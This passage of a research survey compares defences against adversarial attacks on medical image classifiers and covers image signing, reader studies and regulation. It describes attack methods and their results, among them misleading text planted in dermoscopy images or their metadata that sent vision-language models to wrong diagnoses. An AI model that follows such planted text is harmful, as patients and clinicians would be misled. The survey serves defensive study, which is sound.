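AutoAttack, the standard benchmark, had missed much of this weakness. Nie's purifier kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under averaged PGD. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification appeared more robust than adversarial training under AutoAttack but less robust under averaged PGD.

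Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from chance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the purifier's random numbers as well as its parameters, and concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly evade perturbations through randomness and do little to remove them. This matters when someone can submit the same image again, as when an insurer lets claimants resubmit a photograph. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked image only once underestimates this risk. If the purifier fails on a particular image 20% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten submissions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

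*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the earlier high scores to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification per image. It also introduces an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, which a purifier built to remove fine noise tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0% on CIFAR-10. The attack is not bound by the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the 0% is not comparable with the 46.8% above. TARO's own purifier held up considerably better, but it is new, and earlier purifiers also looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

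These attacks take a lot of computing power. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier cut accuracy to about 20%, compared with 70.7% without an attack. It used two high-end graphics cards for two days on 64 images, or about an hour and a half of one card's time per image. Testing a defence on thousands of images would take thousands of hours at that rate, but the time needed for one image would hardly deter someone who wants to alter a single scan.

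*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied diffusion purification to images of metastatic tissue and argued that the method's randomness makes reliable attacks harder to design. Lee and Kim published their stronger attack two months later.

A diffusion model trained only on chest X-rays would come closer than any of these filters to what Finlayson and colleagues hoped for, because it would learn what a chest normally looks like and rebuild every image to match. But *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns that diffusion purifiers push unfamiliar images towards the nearest ones in their training data. If the unfamiliar part of an X-ray is a sign of a rare disease, the purifier could replace it with healthy-looking lung.

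## Do defences work better in radiology than in dermatology?

Chest X-rays vary less from one patient to the next than photographs of moles. If standardised images are easier to defend, as Finlayson and colleagues hoped, defences should work better in radiology than in dermatology. Four groups have tried adversarial training on both kinds of image. Their results slightly favour radiology, but most of the differences could have other causes.

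None of the four studies tested a defence that uses the position of the ribs or any other regular feature of a scan. They tested the weaker claim that a general defence works better on more regular images. An adversarially trained classifier has no separate detector or filter to get past, so PGD run on the trained network is already an adaptive attack.

Experiments with other methods don't settle the question. The kernel density detector of Ma and colleagues was almost perfect on both X-rays and skin images. *MedRDF* lost less accuracy on X-rays than on skin images, but the skin images were far smaller. Without any defence, the skin classifier of Finlayson and colleagues kept more accuracy under transferred PGD attacks than their other classifiers.

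### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation works on any image, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new attack each time. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed such perturbations for classifiers of dermoscopy images, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays. All three were Inception V3 networks, a standard convolutional design, pretrained on ImageNet.

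They then retrained each classifier by making ten patterns against it, adding one at random to half of the training images, and training for five more passes through the data. Next, they computed a new pattern against the retrained classifier, and repeated the whole process five times. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern.

| | Dermoscopy | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
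|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Training images | 7,000 | 7,840 | 1,800 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.7% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Fooling rate before retraining | 92.2% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Fooling rate after retraining | 82.1% | 13.1% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy under attack after retraining | 19% | 87% | 54% |

The last row combines the paper's separate results for each diagnosis. Retraining did not affect accuracy on clean images.

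Retraining failed about equally on X-rays and skin. The fooling rate was much lower on X-rays mainly because fewer answers could change. After retraining, the pattern made the X-ray classifier call almost every chest normal. Half of the chests in the test were normal, so labelling every image normal could change only about 50% of the answers. On skin, the pattern made the classifier call almost every lesion a melanoma. The classifier had given that answer for only about 10% of clean images, so the attack could change up to 90%. The attacker achieved about 93% of the possible changes on X-rays and 91% on skin.

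The defence clearly worked only on OCT, where the attack was also weakest. Hirano and colleagues limited the attack pattern's Euclidean length to a percentage of the average image's length, 4% for skin and X-rays and 6% for OCT. OCT images are much darker, so even at 6% the pattern was only about half as long as on X-rays and a quarter as long as on skin images.

Retraining worked better on X-rays in a second test, where the attacker aimed for one particular diagnosis, melanoma or pneumonia, and used a pattern half as long as before. Before retraining, about 95% of images received that diagnosis. Afterwards, the share fell to about 50% for pneumonia, the same as without an attack, and to about 30% for melanoma, three times the share without an attack. Calculated from the results for each diagnosis, accuracy under this attack after retraining was about 95% on X-rays and 72% on skin images.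 However, the skin classifier had a harder task, because it had to choose between seven diagnoses and faced a pattern about twice as long as the one used on X-rays.

### Adversarial training with PGD

Three other groups trained classifiers on images attacked with PGD. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues trained ResNets with 8 to 50 layers on chest X-rays, dermoscopy images and OCT scans (*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, 2022). Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a different network for each of three tasks: recognising melanoma in dermoscopy images, grading diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs and finding 14 diseases on chest X-rays (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, 2021). For the benchmark in their survey, Dong and colleagues trained fundus and skin classifiers of the same design in the same way and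 tested them against the same attacks.

The table shows results for adversarially trained networks. Clean accuracy is for the defended network, except in the rows from Xu and colleagues, where it is for the undefended one. The rows from Rodriguez and colleagues are for the smallest ResNet, and those from Dong and colleagues are for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Experiment | Images | Diagnoses | Attack | Budget (brightness levels) | Clean | Attacked |
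|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 2 | PGD | 10 | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 2 | PGD | 1 | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Retinal OCT | 4 | PGD | 4 | 78.1% | 47.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chest X-ray | 14 | PGD, 4 steps | 4 | 86.5% | 81.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 2 | PGD, 4 steps | 4 | 87.5% | 80.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Fundus | 4 | PGD, 4 steps | 4 | 89.0% | 25.0% |
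| Dong and colleagues | Fundus | 2 | AutoAttack | 8 | 58.8% | 42.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 2 | AutoAttack | 8 | 61.2% | 34.8% |
| Dong and colleagues | Fundus | 4 | AutoAttack | 8 | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 3 | AutoAttack | 8 | 52.0% | 20.9% |

The first two rows favour radiology the most. The X-ray network, attacked with ten times the budget, kept about the same accuracy as the skin network. Rodriguez and colleagues do not give a unit for these test budgets, but it is presumably brightness levels, since the training budgets were in 255ths.

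The comparison is uneven because the X-ray network was trained against perturbations of up to 3/255 and the skin network against perturbations of only up to 1/255. A skin network trained at 3/255 might have withstood larger attacks too.

The skin results may also be unreliable. The skin collection has 17,800 images, but it comes from HAM10k, a dataset named for its roughly 10,000 photographs. The rest are probably altered copies. Rodriguez and colleagues split the images at random, so copies of the same lesion may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the scores too high. The paper also lists the same clean accuracies for skin and OCT on all four undefended ResNets, which looks like a copying error.

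In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, classifiers for X-rays and skin images scored about the same, at 81.6% and 80.2%. Their proposed method, MPAdvT, which varies the perturbation budget and the number of PGD steps during training, raised the scores to 83.9% and 82.4%.

However, these networks may have been classifying nearly every image the same way. Xu and colleagues also tested them on sequences of images with 14 kinds of ordinary change, such as blur, brightness and rotation. The melanoma classifier's prediction changed from one image to the next 9.5% of the time before adversarial training and 0.0% of the time after MPAdvT. For X-rays, the rate fell from 38.1% to 0.3%.

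A classifier that labels every lesion benign never changes its output, and it scores well when melanomas are rare. In Hirano and colleagues' skin test set, 89% of the lesions were not melanomas. Similarly, most chest X-rays show few of the 14 diseases, so a classifier that marks every disease absent would get most labels right.

Dong and colleagues used the strongest of these attacks in their benchmark, which compared skin photographs with fundus photographs. Fundus photographs belong to ophthalmology rather than radiology, but they are also more standardised than photographs of moles. Under attack, the fundus networks in the table scored about seven points higher than the skin networks.

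Neither would be accurate enough to use in a clinic. With two possible diagnoses, both did worse than random guessing under attack, and neither did much better than guessing on clean images. A training variant called MART raised the fundus accuracy under attack to 49.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 55.0%. A network that gives every patient the same answer is equally accurate with or without an attack, so a small drop from such a low starting point is weak evidence of robustness.

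The ranking also depends on the training method. With another variant, HAT, the fundus classifier that graded retinopathy into four levels fell to 1.7% at the same budget, while the skin classifier with three diagnoses kept 12.5%.

Dong and colleagues included MPAdvT in their benchmark as a method designed for medical diagnosis. When classifiers chose between two diagnoses and the attack budget was 8/255, MPAdvT beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.6 points on fundus photographs and 0.9 points on skin images, but did slightly worse on chest X-rays. The method doesn't depend on what medical images look like, so these results don't show whether a domain-specific defence would do better.

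### Outlining lungs and lesions

The fairest comparison of X-rays with skin images comes from another part of the same benchmark. Dong and colleagues trained one U-Net, a standard network for outlining, to outline skin lesions and another to outline lungs on chest X-rays. Each task had 2,750 images, 2,000 of them for training. The table shows the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline, under white-box PGD.

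| Budget | Skin, undefended | Skin, defended | X-ray, undefended | X-ray, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 1/255 | 0.663 | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.981 |
| 4/255 | 0.243 | 0.803 | 0.391 | 0.932 |
| 8/255 | 0.140 | 0.694 | 0.246 | 0.860 |

At 8/255, the attack lowered the undefended scores on X-rays and skin images by about 0.74 each. Adversarial training recovered about 83% of that loss on X-rays and 75% on skin images, a modest advantage for X-rays with the same network design, training method, budget and number of images.

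Outlining lungs is also an easier task, as the clean scores show. Lungs are in much the same place on every chest X-ray, whereas a skin lesion can have almost any shape. A network could therefore get a fair score on lungs by drawing an average pair and adjusting it slightly. If that explains the result, fixed positioning did help the defence, even though nobody designed the defence to use it.

That kind of help may not extend to diagnosis, because knowing where the lungs usually are doesn't show whether one has collapsed. Dong and colleagues also trained a classifier to find 14 diseases on chest X-rays. With adversarial training, its AUROC was 0.714 on clean images and 0.671 under attacks with a budget of 1/255, but at 8/255 it was 0.355, well below chance.

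X-ray diagnosis had another advantage, which was that adversarial training left the classifier's AUROC on clean images about the same, while it lowered the accuracy of the skin and fundus classifiers. When the researchers halved the maximum perturbation used in training to 4/255, the X-ray classifier's AUROC on clean images was 0.736, compared with 0.710 without adversarial training. They suggest that medical images have such similar backgrounds and anatomy that slightly perturbed copies work as useful extra training examples. They did not test this explanation, and the X-ray classifier also had 8,000 training images, four times as many as the skin classifier.

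### Differences between networks

Differences in network design may explain a gap between specialties, especially in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used a different design for each kind of image. Rodriguez and colleagues found large differences between designs on the same images. On chest X-rays at a budget of 1, an undefended 50-layer ResNet had 0.8% accuracy under PGD, while a simple network with five convolutional layers had 88.4%. They tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, so gradient masking could explain some of the simple network's success. After adversarial training, the smallest ResNet was the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but the largest was the most robust on OCT.

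In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) also found large differences in robustness among five network designs, using AutoAttack on dermoscopic skin images. They report robust accuracy of about 74% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and between 0% and 7% for lightweight designs meant for phones.

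The paper's abstract gives the advantage over the lightweight designs as "over 25%", which is hard to reconcile with the gap of at least 67 points in those figures. The 74% may also be less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the lesions in the skin collection that Hirano and colleagues used were ordinary moles, so calling everything a mole would score 67%.

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the difference between designs was smaller but in the same direction. On skin images at 8/255, a large adversarially trained network kept 31.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.2% for the lightweight MobileNetV2. On fundus photographs, the two networks kept 41.5% and 24.2%. Accuracy was therefore almost ten points higher on fundus photographs than on skin images with the large network, but only one point higher with the small one.

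### The number of diagnoses and the amount of data

Having more diagnoses to choose from makes a classifier harder to defend. Dong and colleagues tested this by training on the same images with different sets of labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.1% to 28.3% on fundus photographs when the number of diagnoses rose from two to four, and from 34.8% to 20.9% on skin images when it rose from two to three. Each drop is about 14 points, about twice the gap between fundus photographs and skin images.

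The number of diagnoses could therefore account for much of the skin classifier's disadvantage in the second test by Hirano and colleagues, where it had seven diagnoses and the X-ray classifier had two. It could also help explain why the fundus classifier did badly in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. It does not explain the gap between fundus photographs and skin images in the benchmark, because fundus photographs did better even when they had more diagnoses.

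Smaller training sets do not explain the poor results on skin either. Hirano and colleagues had almost four times as many skin images as X-rays, and in the benchmark, the skin classifiers trained on about 2,000 images and the fundus classifiers on 960. However, skin classifiers may need more data. In the mathematical model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image has three times as many inputs as a greyscale one of the same size, so it would need about 1.7 times as many examples. None of the four groups tested this by varying only the number of training images.

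Radiology has much larger public image collections than dermatology, but the extra data has not made its classifiers robust to attack. Dong and colleagues took a vision-language model pretrained on radiology images and adversarially trained it on MIMIC, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They tested it on three other collections without further training. With the best of three training methods, PGD attacks reduced AUROC from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert, from 0.702 to 0.541 on the NIH collection and from 0.627 to 0.505 on PadChest. The PadChest result under attack is almost exactly chance, although they describe the robustness as carrying over effectively.

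### Position, colour and disagreement

Some of the gap may still come from the images themselves. The lung outlines fit the idea that fixed positioning helps, and so does one result from pathology, where tissue samples viewed under a microscope have no natural upright position. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, the adversarially trained classifier for microscope images lost about three times as much accuracy under AutoAttack as the one for CT slices. But the two classifiers also had different tasks. A better test would shift and rotate the same X-rays at random before training, then measure how much robustness the network lost.

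Colour might matter too. Hirano and colleagues made universal adversarial patterns using one network and tested them on networks with other designs. The patterns changed about 45% of answers on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. The researchers suggest that colour and the larger number of diagnoses helped the attack transfer to other networks, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. Training one classifier on colour photographs of moles and another on greyscale copies would show how much colour contributes.

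Cameras, lighting and skin tone also vary in dermatology, which could plausibly make defence harder. The only related evidence suggests the opposite. When Xu and colleagues tested ordinary image changes, the undefended X-ray classifier's answers changed 38.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the skin classifier. That may be because the X-ray classifier had 14 labels that could change. The test also included effects such as snow, which no X-ray machine produces, and it did not measure differences in skin tone.

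Skin classifiers may be harder to defend because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so a defence cannot treat an unusual orientation as a sign of tampering. This is still a conjecture. Finlayson and colleagues fooled a skin classifier by rotating an image of a mole, but that classifier had no defence. Hirano and colleagues rotated their training images, both skin and X-ray, by at most 5 degrees, so we can learn little from their comparison about the effect of full rotation.

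Unreliable labels make defence harder in any specialty, and radiologists often misread X-rays too, so disagreement between doctors may not put dermatology at a particular disadvantage. To test the effect of disagreement, researchers could have several specialists label the same images, then compare robust accuracy on the cases where they agreed with the cases where they didn't.

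## Putting a defence into a hospital: cost, regulation and signed images

A company that sells a classifier to hospitals has usually tested a particular version on patients' images and shown the results to a regulator. Adversarial training changes parameters throughout the network, so the company may have to repeat much of that work. It would have to pay for several times as much computation and show that the robust version still diagnoses ordinary patients well enough.

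A detector avoids that cost. But if it relies on the classifier's internal features, as the detectors of Ma and colleagues do, it would need refitting and a new alarm threshold for each new version of the classifier. A filter such as MDDA also needs new tests for each new classifier, because one classifier may depend on fine detail that another ignores.

Hospitals are also slow to install updates, as Finlayson and colleagues noted. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, repeat the usual advice to test every software patch thoroughly before applying it, which is sensible but delays new defences. Other researchers broke adversarial logit pairing after about four months, when a hospital could easily have still been testing it.

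### When the product changes

A new product can make an old defence irrelevant. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested three general vision-language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) on 52 dermoscopy images, half of benign moles and half of melanomas. They used the models' ordinary websites in April 2026 and asked each model about each image three times.

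The attack was a single written word giving the wrong diagnosis, placed in small print in a corner of the picture, in the file's metadata (the descriptive text stored with an image), or in both. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%, wherever the word was. A model that ignored the lesion and repeated the word would have scored 0%.

The attacks did not produce the usual warning signs. The models' stated confidence hardly fell, and for GPT-5.4 it rose. The three answers disagreed for 15% to 25% of lesions on clean images but agreed at least 98% of the time on attacked ones, so someone who repeated the question to check the answer would have trusted the wrong diagnosis more. Güler and colleagues call their result an upper bound because the attacker knew the correct diagnosis and always inserted the opposite.

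Güler and colleagues tested no defences, so the implications for older defences are an inference. Training a network to withstand changes of a few brightness levels does not prepare a different model for a misleading word. A hospital that replaced its skin classifier with a vision-language model would lose the detector fitted to the old network and become vulnerable to a kind of attack that the detector was never meant to catch. The safeguards they suggest include deleting metadata, checking the picture for text and having a dermatologist review every result. These would still be useful after the next change of model because they do not depend on its parameters.

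### Signing an image at capture

Checking whether the file has been altered doesn't depend on the model either. The digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing one pixel by one brightness level gives a different hash. The hospital would store the hash when the scanner makes the image, calculate it again just before diagnosis, and compare the two.

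A hash reveals a change of any size, whereas the detectors of Joel and colleagues missed small perturbations. It also avoids a detector's statistical false alarms. However, harmless processing such as lossy compression also changes the hash, so the comparison has to happen before any such processing.

An attacker who can replace both the image and the stored hash can still get past the check. A digital signature, which Levy and colleagues recommended over the defences they had evaded, prevents this in four steps:

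1. The scanner calculates the hash of the new image.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that no other machine has. The result is the signature.
3. The diagnostic program decrypts the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may have.
4. The program calculates the hash of the image it received and checks that the two hashes match.

An attacker can calculate the hash of an altered scan, but cannot turn it into a valid signature without the private key.

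### What the DICOM standard supports

DICOM is the standard that scanners, archives and workstations use to store and exchange medical images. It has included signatures since 2001. DICOM's *Supplement 41*, which added them, calls them a first step and warns that they do not provide comprehensive security.

Medical images can carry two main kinds of signature. The machine that made the image adds the creator signature, which can show that the pixels have not changed since (DICOM, 2024). The authorization signature is added when a technician or doctor approves the image, and can show that the pixels are the ones that person saw (DICOM, 2026). Scanners that support the creator signature may add it to every image but do not have to. Systems that claim to follow another set of rules, in DICOM (2022), are supposed to check signatures "wherever possible".

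A creator signature must cover the pixels, any graphics laid over them, details of the equipment and several identification numbers. It does not have to cover the patient's name, although a manufacturer can include it. If the signature covers only the required items, someone could change the name on a signed scan, or put a misleading word in an unsigned text field, without invalidating it. The misleading word could affect models that use metadata.

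The standard also leaves each site to decide how to issue and check the certificates that link a public key to its owner (DICOM, 2026). It still allows signers to use MD5, a hash function that its own inventors advise against. Two different files with the same MD5 hash are now easy to make, so a dishonest signer could sign one and later swap in the other. Altering a scan that somebody else has already signed is much harder.

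### Why few hospitals use signatures

Most scanners could not sign images when Eichelberg and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2020. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* describes a study led by the radiologist Benoit Desjardins, who said manufacturers had not implemented most of DICOM's security features. Levy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some scanners supported signing. None of these sources gives a percentage, and support may have improved since. Desjardins advised hospitals to ask for DICOM's security features in purchase contracts, since manufacturers have little reason to add features that customers do not request.

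A hospital does not have to replace every scanner to sign its images. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal to put a small computer between the scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes. The signature protects the image only from that point on, so the connection from the scanner to the computer must also be secure.

Partial adoption leaves a serious gap, because an attacker can delete the signature. If the hospital accepts unsigned images from its older machines, the altered scan will look like one of them. To close the gap, the diagnostic program would have to reject unsigned images or at least raise an alarm, which is impractical until nearly every machine signs its images.

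Signatures also expire after a few years, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in old encryption. This hardly matters for a scan diagnosed within minutes, but it matters more when an insurer checks an old claim or a radiologist compares a new mammogram with one from ten years ago. A trusted outside service can certify the date of a signature, but that certificate eventually expires too.

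An alternative is a watermark, which hides information in the pixels as a faint pattern and is therefore harder to remove than a signature. But watermarks slightly degrade the image and have no common standard. Eichelberg and colleagues also warn that a network could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. For example, if only the hospital with the sickest patients used watermarks, a classifier might treat the watermark as a sign of illness.

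### Attacks that happen before signing

Like a stored fingerprint of the image, a signature can show that the image has not changed since signing, but not that it was trustworthy when it was signed. It cannot reveal a patch on the camera lens or a misleading camera angle. It also cannot help if the key's owner is dishonest or an attacker has taken over the scanner's computer.

These gaps are wider in dermatology, where the doctor who would profit from a false diagnosis may also be the one taking the photograph. A radiologist rarely controls how a CT scanner turns its measurements into an image. Signing should therefore work better in radiology, though the reason is that the hospital controls the equipment, not that chest images look alike.

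Phones can sign photographs too. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, does so using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. But a signed photograph of a mole may not reach the classifier intact, because messaging apps often compress pictures and delete the data attached to them, and a screenshot is a new image without the original signature. If the clinic signs the photograph only when it arrives, the signature protects against later tampering but not against anything that happened on the phone.

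A clinic could reduce the problem by using its own app to take, sign and upload the photograph in one step. A patient could still point the phone at a screen showing somebody else's melanoma. Photographing a screen would probably disrupt a faint perturbation, much as scanning disrupted the attacks on handwritten digits, but it would preserve a convincing edit that added or removed a lesion.

### Whether radiologists notice altered images

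Hospitals that don't sign their images might hope that doctors would spot an altered scan. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this with five breast-imaging specialists in the mammogram study mentioned earlier, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They added signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and removed them from cancerous ones using a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that another cannot tell from real ones.

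Altering the mammograms changed the diagnostic network's answer for 69.1% of those it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it for 209 of 319.

The specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. Next, they studied 100 examples showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

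| Specialist's experience | Altered images caught, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising, but it clearly helped only the specialist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years caught more altered images mainly by calling more images fake, including half of the real ones. After the training, the least experienced did slightly worse than guessing. The participants had also been told to look for fakes, and half of the images were fake. A radiologist with a full day's scans to read would have much less reason to suspect any of them.

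Unlike the adversarial examples in most of this report, these images had changes to the visible signs of disease. The diagnostic network separated altered images with added cancer from those with cancer removed more reliably (AUROC 0.94) than it separated real cancers from healthy breasts (0.82). Its outputs were mostly reasonable for what the altered images showed. A perfectly robust classifier would produce similar outputs, so adversarial training would not help. A signature made at capture would expose the change.

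Ordinary perturbations don't visibly change the signs of disease, so Zhou and colleagues expect a radiologist to notice that the program's answer doesn't match the image. This safeguard is useful where a specialist examines every scan, but not where an insurer or an autonomous screening program relies on the classifier alone.

### How likely an attack is

There seems to be no documented case of anyone attacking a medical classifier with an adversarial example outside research. Finlayson and colleagues knew of none in health care in 2019, and the *Diagnostic Imaging* report said that no attack had focused on medical imaging. Both statements are now several years old. Levy and colleagues argued in 2022 that the threat was real, based on data breaches and demonstrations by researchers. A successful attack might go unnoticed, however, because the altered image would look normal.

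Fraud gives people a motive to attack medical classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 billion for medical fraud, but much of it is far simpler than an adversarial attack. For example, a doctor who wants to overcharge can submit the code for a more expensive procedure. Altering images becomes worthwhile mainly when insurers start using classifiers to check claims.

Access may not be difficult either. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in 67 countries. Copies of these images could help an attacker train a substitute model, although being able to copy an image does not mean being able to replace it in a hospital's archive.

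How well such a substitute works depends on what it shares with the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured this using randomly initialised networks and a perturbation budget of about 2.5 brightness levels. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs.

| What the substitute shared with the target | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
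|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Design and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Design only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Training images only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Neither, and half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who had neither the target model's design nor its training images did much less damage, especially with a smaller image collection. The attacker still trained the substitute model on images from the same public dataset as the target's, so an outsider with scans from another hospital might do even less damage.

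Pretraining on ImageNet removes much of this protection. When both networks were pretrained, an attack built on a network of a different design lowered the target's AUROC on fundus photographs from 0.94 to 0.24, although both were trained on the same images. In another test, the attacker had neither the target's design nor its training images, and the target was trained on only about 3,900 photographs. Its AUROC still fell from 0.88 to 0.45. Without pretraining, the attack barely affected the small network, but its AUROC on clean images was only 0.61.

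Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep a product's design and training data private and to consider unusual designs and random starting parameters, in addition to other defences. They still recommend publishing how the product was tested. Secrecy makes an attack harder but is a poor main defence for a product that an attacker can buy. A dishonest customer could often submit images to the product and see its outputs, which the attackers in these experiments could not do.

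### Workarounds

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to treating doctors as attackers. People who work with automated systems often adjust what they enter to correct the system's mistakes. He cites welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' details so that the decisions came closer to what the caseworkers thought their clients needed.

When nobody knows the right answer, as with a borderline mole, an adversarial attack that makes a program's answer wrong can look identical to a workaround that corrects it. Slee argues that checking hashes would block both, leaving doctors with less room for judgement and insurers with more power. Finlayson and colleagues themselves imagine a doctor who words a record so that a program will approve painkillers for a patient who badly needs them.

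The objection is stronger for billing codes and written records than for images. Signing does not stop a doctor who disagrees with a skin classifier from taking another photograph, and the doctor has little legitimate reason to add a calculated pattern to the pixels. But if an insurer uses the classifier to refuse treatment, signing should come with an open way to challenge the decision, because it also protects the classifier's mistakes from tampering.

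Finlayson and colleagues suggested that regulators might wait, because they worried that early rules could lock hospitals into guarding against the wrong attacks and delay useful software. Slee also criticises this suggestion, arguing that leaving out the cost of supervision makes automated diagnosis look cheaper than it is.

### What regulators require

Section 524B, a 2022 amendment to US medical device law, took effect in March 2023. Companies applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet must plan how to find and fix security flaws, provide updates and list the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its cybersecurity guidance in June 2025 to cover this law. The guidance recommends analysing threats and testing the device's security, but does not set a minimum robust accuracy. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices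 includes adversarial examples, under the name "model evasion", among the threats to consider.

The FDA has also made retraining easier. A company can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model and how the company will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A company could use a plan to schedule regular adversarial training, but an unexpected attack might require a change that the plan does not cover.

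Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which mentions adversarial examples directly, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

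Those duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must follow the general security requirements of the EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

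Article 15 does not prescribe a particular defence or a level of robust accuracy, so a manufacturer could presumably cite signed images and restricted access as part of how it complies. Neither the American nor the European rules specifically require hospitals to sign images. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the United States could add this requirement to its existing rules for hospital laboratories.
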